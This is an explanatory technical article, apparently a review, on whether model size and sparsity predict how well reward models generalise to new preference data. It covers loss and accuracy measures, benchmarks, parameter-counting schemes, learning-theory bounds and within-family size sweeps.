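# Model size and sparsity as predictors of generalisation in reward models

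## Reward models, new preference data and the ways of counting parameters

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. Developers train it on preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses and a label marking the response a person preferred. Training pushes the model to score the preferred response higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second language model, the policy, learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

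Both uses go beyond the training pairs, because users bring new prompts and a policy in training writes responses unlike any the annotators saw. A reward model therefore has to rank new kinds of pairs well, and developers would like to know how well it will do so before they pay for the training run. The number of parameters is the obvious predictor to try, since it is usually in the model's name, and sparsity is another candidate. But "size" and "sparsity" can each refer to several different quantities, and "predicts" also has several meanings.

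### From language model to score

The starting point is an ordinary language model, the base model. It turns a text into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and its output layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the usual conversion: copy the model, take off the output layer and put in a linear layer that gives a single number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the result as

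r(x, y) = ⟨u, h⟩

where x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state for the two together and u the weights of the new layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, h has 4,096 entries, so the new layer has 4,096 weights. Everything else comes from the base model.

Training rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual label:

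loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it, and a score of 4.5 means little by itself.

A generative reward model keeps the output layer and generates its verdict as text. In the standard form, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give in *RRC*, the model reads an instruction, the prompt and both responses, then produces a token, A or B, for the better response. The training loss is the negative log probability of the correct token. Some versions generate reasoning before the verdict. Razin and colleagues mention a variant that reads one response, answers whether it is good, and uses the probability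 of "Yes" as the reward. Implicit reward models have no scoring layer. Their reward is how much more probable a response is under the trained language model than under the original one.

A verdict must still be converted into a score before it can serve as a reward, and this causes problems in practice. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3B Llama model on the same preference data. The generative model ranked responses much better, but most of its advantage disappeared when its token probabilities were used as rewards in reinforcement learning. Written reasoning also makes parameter count a less reliable measure of computation, since a small model that writes a long analysis may use more compute per pair than a large model that scores in a single pass.

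### From scores to accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three answers about Schrödinger's cat, with their scores from an 8B reward model. The correct answer, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A wrong answer that differs only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. The model therefore scored the correct answer above one wrong answer and below the other, an accuracy of one half on these two pairs.

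That makes two preference pairs. In the pair with the short wrong answer, the correct answer leads by 0.01, which counts as a success and gives a loss of 0.688. In the pair with the long wrong answer, it trails by 0.18, which counts as a failure and gives a loss of 0.787. Accuracy is 50% and the mean loss is 0.738, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives every answer the same score. Multiplying all three scores by ten leaves their order, and so the accuracy, unchanged, but raises the mean loss to 1.30 because the correct answer in the second pair now trails by 1.8. Loss can therefore change while accuracy stays the same, so their curves against model size may have different shapes.

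Small test sets add noise. RM-Bench has 129 prompts in its chat section. If a reward model's true accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy on 129 pairs has a standard error of about four points, which is as large as many of the differences that people try to explain by model size.

### Same-source and new preference data

Developers usually hold back part of their preference data for testing. These same-source test data share prompts, response models and annotators with the training pairs. New preference data differ in at least one of these, or in the labelling criteria.

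A reward model can be much less accurate on new preference data than on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model on HelpSteer3, a set of graded human preferences. It reached 79.3% on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, 73.5% on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a set of two-way human choices. Only part of the 18-point fall between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful reflects poor generalisation. The same base model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% there, so nearly seven of the 18 points reflect a harder or noisier test. The other twelve or so are a better measure of what failed to carry over, but still a rough one, because Anthropic Helpful has more than six times as many training pairs as HelpSteer3 and some of the gap may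 come from quantity.

What exactly had shifted? Everything at once, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389. For Anthropic Helpful the figures are 162 and 56. The response models and the labelling procedure differ too. Controlled tests change one thing at a time:

- **Prompts.** Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the same labellers throughout.
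- **Response models.** Lin and colleagues also kept the prompts and labelling protocol of UltraFeedback but had Llama-3 8B models write new responses. Razin and colleagues changed only the surface, by paraphrasing or translating the responses.
- **Annotators.** Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, compared GPT-4's labels with those of human annotators on a sample of their pairs. The two agreed on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs, so a change of annotator alone can reverse about a quarter of the labels.
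- **Criteria.** Of two harmlessness sets that Le and colleagues use, PKU-SafeRLHF asks which response is safer, while RAIL applies several responsible-AI criteria.

Disagreement among annotators also limits accuracy. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for some older human-labelled sets, including Anthropic's, at 60 to 70%. The 72.6% above is slightly higher than that range, so the ceiling is approximate. Still, a score of 65% may be close to the best available on such data, although it is poor on checkable mathematics.

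Most comparisons between reward models use one of five public benchmarks. RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 pairs in four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), with a chance level of 50%. RM-Bench mostly takes both responses in a pair from the same model, with subtle errors added to the rejected one. It also varies their length and formatting, and its "hard" accuracy is measured on pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. RMB, from Zhou and colleagues, covers 49 scenarios with over 18,000 pairs, written by 14 models and labelled by GPT-4, and also tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines 16,038 human votes from the public website Chatbot Arena with answers whose correctness a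 program can check, and compared PPE scores with the results of actual RLHF runs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, the majority of them human-written and previously unseen, and most require the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, because a model has to score the correct answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that wins each comparison 90% of the time would beat all three wrong answers only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent, and chance accuracy falls from 50% to 25%. RewardBench and RM-Bench also took prompts from existing public test sets, so they aren't new data for every model. For a reward model trained on the same prompts, the benchmark is closer to a test on data from the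 same source as its training data.

### Four ways to count parameters

Total parameters are all the weights a model stores. Active parameters are the weights the model uses to process one token. Trained parameters are the weights updated during reward training. Non-zero parameters are the weights that are not equal to zero. This last count matters mainly after pruning, which sets the least useful weights to zero.

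In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights, so the total and active parameter counts are equal. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through a few of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that memory use scales with total parameters, while computation per token scales with active parameters.

The number of trained parameters can be far smaller than either. The common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. Developers can add BA to W after training, so the finished model is no bigger than before. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) notes, the correction has rank × (inputs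 + outputs) parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while its correction at rank 16, the rank that Le and colleagues used, has 131,072 parameters.

Rank-16 adapters on all seven large matrices in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers have 42 million weights in total. The base model has 8.0 billion, but half a billion of these are in the output layer, which the reward model doesn't use. An "8B" reward model of this kind therefore has 7.5 billion parameters, of which about half a percent are trained.

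Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is the mixture-of-experts example. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) lists 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters, in 48 layers with 128 experts each, eight of them active per token. *Function Over Form* (2026) gives a hidden state of 2,048 entries and an expert width of 768 for a model with the same architecture. Each expert consists of three matrices of that shape, or 4.7 million weights. All the experts together hold 29.0 billion weights, and the eight active in each layer hold 1.8 billion across all layers. Every token uses the remaining 1.5 billion or so, which include the attention layers. Conversion to a reward model removes 0.3 billion from both the total and active counts.

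| Parameters | Dense 8B, rank-16 adapters | 30B-A3B mixture of experts, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.5 billion | 30.2 billion |
| Active per token | 7.5 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Trained | 0.04 billion | 30.2 billion |
| Non-zero | 7.5 billion | 30.2 billion |

The mixture has four times as many total parameters as the dense model but less than half as many active parameters, so which reward model is larger depends on the measure used. The number of trained parameters depends on where adapters are added, which model names don't include. Rank-16 adapters on the mixture's attention matrices alone have 13 million weights, and extending them to every expert raises that to 844 million.

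Neither model in the table has been pruned, so each model's non-zero parameter count equals its total. Setting half the weights in the dense model's layers to zero would leave about 4.0 billion non-zero parameters. That count would rise again if an adapter's correction BA were added to the pruned matrices, because BA generally has no zeros.

### Three senses of sparsity

A mixture-of-experts model is sparse in its activity. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only eight of its 128 experts for any given token, though it may use all of them over a long text. Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are zero, whatever the token. Feature sparsity is a property of the reward, not of the network that computes it. A reward is feature-sparse if it depends on only a few of the available features, for instance if nearly all the entries of u in the formula above are zero.

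These properties are independent. A dense, unpruned 8B model can compute a reward that depends only on response length, which is as feature-sparse as a reward can be. It would also be a bad reward, since using few features helps only if they are the right ones. Frick and colleagues include a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel in their correctness tests, and it picked the correct answer 46% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

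The term "mixture-of-experts reward model" can be misleading. Some researchers use it for a system in which each expert gives its own reward and a router weights the experts according to the prompt. *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) trains such a system, with a penalty that favours a few contributing experts per comparison. The penalty makes the combination of rewards sparse, but the underlying language model may be entirely dense.

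### Three senses of "predicts"

The claim that parameter count predicts accuracy on new preference data could mean that, within one model family trained with a fixed recipe, accuracy rises by a certain number of points with each doubling of size. It could also mean that ranking reward models from many families by size gives a similar order to ranking them by accuracy. Rank correlation measures this similarity, and is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Or the claim could mean that a formula containing the parameter count forecasts the accuracy of an untested model with a small error.

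An invented example shows the difference between the first two. Family P has models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with accuracies of 72, 76 and 80%. Family Q has models of 4, 9 and 27 billion with accuracies of 64, 68 and 73%. Within each family, larger models are always more accurate, but across all six models the rank correlation between size and accuracy is 0.03. The slope within family P is therefore useful to someone already working with that family, but size doesn't help anyone choose between the two families.

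Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, use the second and third senses. They trained reward models from 40 base models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters and correlated the results with 33 standard language-model benchmarks and with training figures such as parameter count. With 40 models, a correlation of about 0.32 passes the usual significance test but accounts for only a tenth of the variance. They also checked how many of the top k models by a given measure were among the top k reward models. Several benchmarks that correlated at 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy still did poorly at identifying the best few models, which is what a developer with money for one training run needs. They also tried forecasting with a regression that included parameter count among its inputs.

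A small forecasting error can be just as uninformative. On the chat section of RewardBench, Ahrabian and colleagues found that nearly all their models scored between 90 and 95%. A forecast of 92.5% for every model would be off by at most 2.5 points in that range, but it would ignore size and every other fact about the models, and it could not rank any of them.

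## What learning theory says about parameter counts

Classical learning theory puts an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on fresh data from the same source. In the simplest results, that limit grows with the number of parameters. These results give reason to expect that a reward model with billions of weights and a few thousand preference pairs will do badly on held-out pairs, but the 8B model that Le and colleagues trained got 79.3% of its held-out HelpSteer3 pairs right.

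### The classical bound

Take one model, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its error on m random examples will be close to its true error, to within roughly 1/√m, for the same reason that a poll of m voters comes close to the electorate. Training spoils this argument, because it picks a model that happens to do well on the sample. The usual repair is to make the estimate hold for every model that training could have picked, all at once, and the price is a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, state a standard version. With probability at least 1 − δ,

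test error − training error ≤ Δ √((L + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here Δ is the range of the error, m is the number of independent examples and L is the length of a description of the trained model in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Storing N parameters at b bits each gives L ≈ 0.69bN, so for large N the limit grows like √(N/m).

An 8B reward model has 7.5 billion parameters, so at four bits per parameter L is 20.8 billion. With 7,000 preference pairs, L is divided by 14,000, which gives about 1.5 million, whose square root is about 1,200. Pairwise error runs from 0 to 1, so Δ is 1, and the bound limits the gap to about 120,000 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because the gap can never exceed 100 points. To bring the bound down to 10 points, a developer would need about a trillion pairs, or a way to describe the trained model in about 200 bits.

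Counting only the trained parameters is legitimate, since the developer fixed the base model before the preference data came in. It helps less than one might hope:

| What reward training changes | Trained parameters | Largest gap the bound allows, 7,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 7.5 billion | 120,000 points |
| Rank-16 adapters | 42 million | 9,100 points |
| The scoring layer only | 4,096 | 90 points |

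Even in the last row, a model that ranked every training pair correctly would have a guaranteed test accuracy of only 10%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Generalisation bounds based on parameter count are true but vacuous, and they also have the wrong shape as a function of parameter count. If their only flaw were overly large constants, parameter count would still rank models correctly by how well they generalise.

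### Why counting fails

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with random labels in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of the image classifier Inception, with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. With the true labels and no regularisation (techniques to reduce overfitting), the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. They then gave every training image a random label and changed nothing else. The network again reached 100% on the training images, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about chance for ten classes.

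The same network, trained on the same number of examples, had a generalisation gap of 14 points with ordinary labels and 90 with random labels. A formula that uses only the parameter count and the number of examples can't give both results. A bound that holds for any labels has to cover the random ones, so it can't fall much below 90 points for the ordinary ones. Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure that theorists often use instead of a parameter count, has the same limitation because it measures how well a class of models can fit random labels.

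This kind of memorisation takes very few parameters. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. For 7,000 pairs, n is 14,000, the number of responses, and d is 4,096, the size of the hidden state in an 8B Llama model. So 32,096 weights are enough to give each response any score, and therefore to reproduce any labelling of the pairs, provided no response occurs twice. A 7.5-billion-parameter reward model has over 200,000 times as many.

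*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why training does not confine the network to a small, simple set of solutions: if it did, the network could not have fit the random labels, and its training error would have stayed high. Training may still tend towards simple solutions when the data allow them, but a parameter count doesn't measure that tendency.

Second, test error can rise and then fall again as a network grows. The textbook curve of error against size is U-shaped, because small models underfit and large ones overfit. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trained ResNet18 image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Test loss fell, rose as the networks approached the size at which they could just fit the training data, then fell again as they became wider still, a pattern called double descent. A network that can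 only just fit its data needs very precise weights to do so, because it must fit the noise too, while a much wider network can fit the same data in many ways, and training can settle on a solution that is less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

To measure this delicacy Maddox and colleagues use effective dimension, the number of directions in parameter space that the data actually determine. If moving the weights in some direction sharply raises the training loss, the data have determined that direction. If the loss stays flat, they haven't. The eigenvalues λ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measure the steepness, and the effective dimension is

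N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

for some positive constant z. A direction with λ far above z adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one with λ far below z adds nearly 0. Suppose z is 1. A model with four parameters and eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 has an effective dimension of 2.4. A model with ten parameters, one eigenvalue of 50, one of 0.1 and eight of 0.01 has an effective dimension of 1.15. The larger model is the simpler one by this measure.

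Similarly, once the ResNets were wide enough to fit the training data, their effective dimension and test loss both fell as width grew. Maddox and colleagues also ran a smaller demonstration, using a classifier with 2,181 parameters and 1,000 data points. Moving the weights a long way along the 500 flattest directions did not change the predicted label of any point, but moving them about a hundredth as far along the three steepest directions substantially changed the decision boundary.

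Effective dimension is an imperfect replacement for parameter count. Rescaling a network's weights can change the Hessian without changing any prediction, so Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parameterisation. Effective dimension also tracks test loss only when training loss is near zero, which a reward model trained for a single pass over its preference pairs may never reach. The biggest problem for a developer choosing a base model is that effective dimension can't be computed until training ends.

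### An objection about what goes on the axis

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that double descent may be partly an artefact of how parameters are counted. The paper re-examines the best-known examples outside deep learning: decision trees, boosting and linear regression.

In the tree experiment, the original researchers added leaves to a single tree until it could take no more, then added parameters by averaging over more and more trees. The error curve is U-shaped or levels off as the number of leaves grows, while adding trees makes error fall and then level off. Joining the two curves end to end produces a double descent, and Curth and colleagues could shift or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees at a different point.

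Linear regression has the same hidden switch. With n examples and more than n features, the standard solution (the one with the smallest weights) fits only n dimensions. Adding more features improves the choice of those dimensions without using the labels. Curth and colleagues then applied their own measure of effective parameters, based on how strongly each prediction depends on individual training labels. For instance, an average over the k nearest of n examples has n/k effective parameters. When they plotted test error against this measure, all three double descent curves returned to roughly the traditional U shape.

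Curth and colleagues say that the Hessian-based measure can't explain double descent in linear regression, because there it doesn't fall once parameters outnumber examples. But Maddox and colleagues report a linear example in which the measure rises and falls with test error, so the two papers conflict on this case. The example has 200 data points and 20 informative features among many useless ones. Curth and colleagues leave the question open for deep networks.

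Their objection is still relevant to reward models. A developer can add parameters by raising the rank of the adapters, which increases the number of weights fitted to the preference data. Moving from an 8B to a 70B base model also adds parameters, but it mostly provides a richer representation that pretraining built without preference labels, much as the surplus features do in the regression. The parallel is loose, but a plot of accuracy against parameters that mixes the two kinds of increase could take almost any shape.

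### Large tests of complexity measures

If raw parameter counts fail to predict generalisation, another complexity measure might succeed, and around 2020 two groups tested many candidates. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 image classifiers and tested 40 measures on them. Their main analysis covers 2,187 planned networks, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. All reached about the same training loss. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is −1 when two orderings are opposite, to compare each measure with the networks' generalisation gaps.

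A good complexity measure should have a correlation close to 1 with the generalisation gap. Parameter count scored −0.175 overall, −0.171 when only width changed and −0.909 when only depth changed, so models with more parameters tended to have smaller gaps. With its sign reversed, parameter count would predict the gap very well when depth changes but only weakly when width changes. Width adds parameters too, so the strong result for depth doesn't come from the count itself. Sharpness measures, which are based on how small a change to the weights can raise training error, did best. A version that accounts for the size of each weight scored 0.484 overall.

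Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging measures by their average performance, because a theory that is right on average may be wrong every time in some settings. They scored each of 24 measures by its worst setting, using more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, and none did better than chance. Most measures held up when the size of the training set changed, but changes in width and depth made every measure fail in some setting. *Position* (2025) makes a similar objection, arguing that many generalisation measures are fragile. Parameter count is stable because training doesn't change it, but this also means it can't be used to distinguish the Inception network trained on true labels from the one trained on random labels.

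All these networks were image classifiers trained from scratch. Reward models start from a pretrained language model, so these results are historical background more than evidence about how reward models generalise.

### Bounds for large language models

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) still attributes the vacuousness of the standard bounds for language models largely to their immense numbers of parameters. There are ways round this, and Finzi and colleagues take one: treat each token, instead of each document, as a data point. They study pretraining in the compute-optimal regime, in which developers split a fixed computing budget between model size and data in the best proportion. That works out at about 20 training tokens per parameter at every scale. The main quantity in their bound is

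C ≈ (parameters / tokens) × bits per parameter × 0.69

At three bits per parameter, C is about 0.1 regardless of model size. In the worked example, the bound allows a generalisation gap of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound isn't vacuous, but it is loose compared with a training loss of around 2 nats.

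If C stays constant, larger models do better because two smaller terms shrink. The loss varies less from token to token in a larger model, and rounding the weights to a few bits does less damage. Finzi and colleagues measured both effects on Pythia, an open family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, leaving out the largest because it failed to compress properly. They also estimated how much information the models had absorbed from their data, and found that it grew roughly as the square root of parameter count, so a model with four times the parameters had absorbed about twice as much.

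None of this carries over to reward training, because the result requires data to grow in step with the model, and developers who compare reward models of several sizes normally train them all on the same pairs. Training 7.5 billion parameters on 7,000 pairs also means more than a million parameters per label, and at that ratio the formula gives a C of 2.2 million instead of 0.1. The result does support the claim that larger base models can be expected to predict text better, and a reward model inherits any benefit from that.

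*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features from a learned dictionary, on the order of 10⁴, instead of parameters, on the order of 10⁹. For Google's Gemma-2B, the resulting bound is 13.6 bits per token, compared with 18.0 for random guessing and a measured loss of 6.4. For GPT-2 Small, the bound is 14.8 bits, compared with 15.6 for random guessing, but it rises to 20.1 and becomes vacuous when the calibration sample shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000. Counting features can therefore give a non-vacuous bound where counting weights does not, but only by a narrow margin, and again only for next-token prediction. Theorists have also derived bounds for mixture-of-experts models, and rates of learning for rewards that depend on few features.

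### Margin and connectivity

Preference data have structure that general bounds do not account for. Some pairs are easy because one response is much better, and others are nearly tied. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses this variation to derive sharper bounds for neural reward models when preferences are clear. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, also consider how the training pairs relate to the test pairs.

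Let r* be the true reward, the one that people's choices reflect. The margin of a pair of responses y and y′ to a prompt x is the difference between their true rewards, r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′). A learned reward orders the pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin. An error of 1.5 cannot reverse a pair with a margin of 2, but it can reverse one with a margin of 0.5.

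Connectivity measures how far agreement on the training pairs forces agreement on the test pairs. Take any two rewards f and g that the model could represent, and compare the score differences they assign to the same pair. Average the squared disagreement over the training pairs, divide by its average over the test pairs, and look for the f and g that make the ratio smallest:

λ = min over f, g of (mean squared disagreement on training pairs) / (mean squared disagreement on test pairs)

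Suppose the two responses in each training pair have almost the same length, while lengths in the test pairs vary widely. Two reward functions that differ only in the weight they put on length will agree almost perfectly on the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs. If the squared difference in length averages 0.01 in training pairs and 1 in test pairs, λ is at most 0.01. The training data barely constrain the weight on length, no matter how many pairs of the same kind the developer adds.

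The resulting guarantee, for any threshold k, is

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² λ)

where D is a constant. Say 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1 and D × complexity is 0.01. With λ at 0.5 the guarantee is 88%, and with λ at 0.05 it is 70%.

Size affects this guarantee in three ways, not all in the same direction. The complexity term is a Rademacher complexity, so for a network that can memorise its labels the guarantee is as vacuous as the classical one. Connectivity falls or stays the same when the set of possible rewards expands, because a larger set contains more candidates for the worst f and g. But a larger base model also changes the features instead of only adding rewards to the old set, so its connectivity could be higher or lower. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the model can represent r*, which is more likely for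 a richer model.

In a synthetic test with 16 items and a known true reward, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Their test on real preferences is closer to the question here. They froze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained only a linear scoring layer, with the Bradley-Terry loss, on 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, SHP (which infers preferences from Reddit votes) and UltraFeedback. They tested every model on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, relabelled by a published 8B reward model, and averaged the results over five runs.

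| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varies by eight points across the rows, even though total parameters, trained parameters and the number of pairs are the same in each. SHP has higher accuracy than two datasets with larger margins, as its higher connectivity would suggest, but UltraFeedback has higher accuracy than SHP, with a larger margin and lower connectivity.

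The evidence for the theory itself is weaker. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of two explanatory variables, and one comparison runs against the theory. HH-RLHF has both a larger margin and nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF, yet it scores slightly lower, though the difference is within the noise. The table also gives margins for the learned rewards, whereas the theorem concerns the true reward. A learned margin can grow because all the scores have been scaled up, without any change in accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues note that connectivity equals 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's estimated connectivity to its own test set is about 0.0009. Estimating the most extreme of 4,096 directions from a finite sample is noisy, which may explain part of the shortfall. The values are safer as a ranking of datasets than as inputs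 to the formula.

### When the test data come from elsewhere

Nearly every result above concerns test data from the same source as the training data. The classical bound and the image experiments both assume this. *VRM* (2026), which derives a bound for a reward model of its own design, assumes pairs drawn independently from a single distribution. The guarantee of Finzi and colleagues is narrower still, since it holds the training contexts fixed and covers only how well the model would predict if the next token were redrawn.

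Connectivity is the exception because it compares two sets of pairs, but it still assumes the same true reward underlies both. It can therefore cover new prompts and new response models, but not annotators with different preferences or a change in labelling criteria.

Other theorists treat the shift as a separate source of error. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves one bound without shift and another for a corrected method, which gives more weight to training pairs that resemble the policy's current responses. Reweighting can't supply kinds of response that the training pairs lack. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives the shift its own term in the bound. More preference data can improve the fit on the training distribution, but reducing the shift requires data closer to what the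 policy writes.

For the 8B model of Le and colleagues, a capacity bound would apply to the drop from its training accuracy to its accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs. A developer couldn't use even a perfectly tight bound of this kind to determine whether a larger model would have lost less accuracy on Anthropic Helpful.

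## Experiments that vary size within one model family

Experiments can test whether a larger model would have lost less accuracy on Anthropic Helpful. Researchers usually take base models of several sizes from one family, meaning models that one developer released together with the same general design and similar pretraining data. They train each model on the same preference pairs, then test them all on a different set of pairs. They often summarise such a size sweep as a slope, the percentage points of pairwise accuracy gained each time the parameter count doubles.

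### Two early sweeps on same-source data

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Doubling model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the training data raised it by about 1.1.

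A year later, another OpenAI team ran the same kind of experiment on long answers to questions, which a version of GPT-3 wrote with the help of a web browser. There, doubling the reward model's parameters added only about 0.4 points, while doubling the comparisons added about 1.8. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so the slopes imply the following gains:

| Change | Reddit summaries (2020) | Web-assisted answers (2021) |
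|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | +6.0 points | +1.3 points |
| Ten times the comparisons | +3.7 points | +6.0 points |

In the summary experiment, doubling the model's size helped as much as tripling the number of comparisons, which would favour using a larger model. In the web experiment, doubling the size helped only as much as adding about 17% more comparisons, so a developer would do better to spend money on annotators than on a larger model.

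Part of the difference may come from the range of sizes, since the web experiment went up to 175 billion parameters and the summary experiment stopped at 13 billion. At 1.8 points per doubling, going from 13 to 175 billion would add nearly seven points, and noisy labels may make a gain that large impossible. Labellers in the summary project agreed with one another on only 72% of the training comparisons, and the 6.7B reward model was already approaching the accuracy of a single human. If gains shrink as accuracy nears its ceiling, the web experiment will have a flatter slope even if the two tasks are otherwise alike.

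The web team may also have had too few comparisons for extra parameters to matter, which would fit its large gain from data. The team described its trend with parameter count as noisier than its trend with data, so 0.4 is a rough figure. The two experiments differed in task, range of sizes and data, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

Both slopes come from test data with the same source as the training data. Stiennon and colleagues also tested two of their reward models on summaries of news articles, after training them only on Reddit posts. The 1.3B model agreed with the labellers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7B model 66.5%, a gain of 1.7 points per doubling. That is almost the same as the slope on Reddit summaries, so in this case the benefit of size carried over to new prompts. The comparison includes only two models, though, and the larger one agreed with the labellers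 nearly as often as they agreed with each other (66.9%).

A larger model can still have the same faults as a smaller one. In another test, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. The 1.3B model preferred the improved version 79.4% of the time, the 6.7B model 82.8% and a separate group of people 84.1%. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the 6.7B model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

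### A power law for a different task

More recently, researchers have looked for scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from size. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first train their reward models, called POLAR, on a task that needs no human labels. The model receives a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and learns to give a higher score when the same language model generated both responses. They then fine-tune it on about 150,000 examples ranked by people.

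They trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on the first task and fitted the validation loss with

loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.0425), or 0.971, so each doubling lowers it by about 3%. A loss of 0.500 would fall to 0.485. Ten times the parameters lower the loss by 9%, and halving it would take about 12 million times the parameters.

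The formula fits the five points very well, with an R² of 0.99. But the points span only a factor of 20 in size, over which loss falls by 12%. Over this range, a power law and a straight line against the logarithm of size differ by at most about 0.2%, so the good fit is weak evidence for the power law in particular. The two curves would differ noticeably only at much larger sizes.

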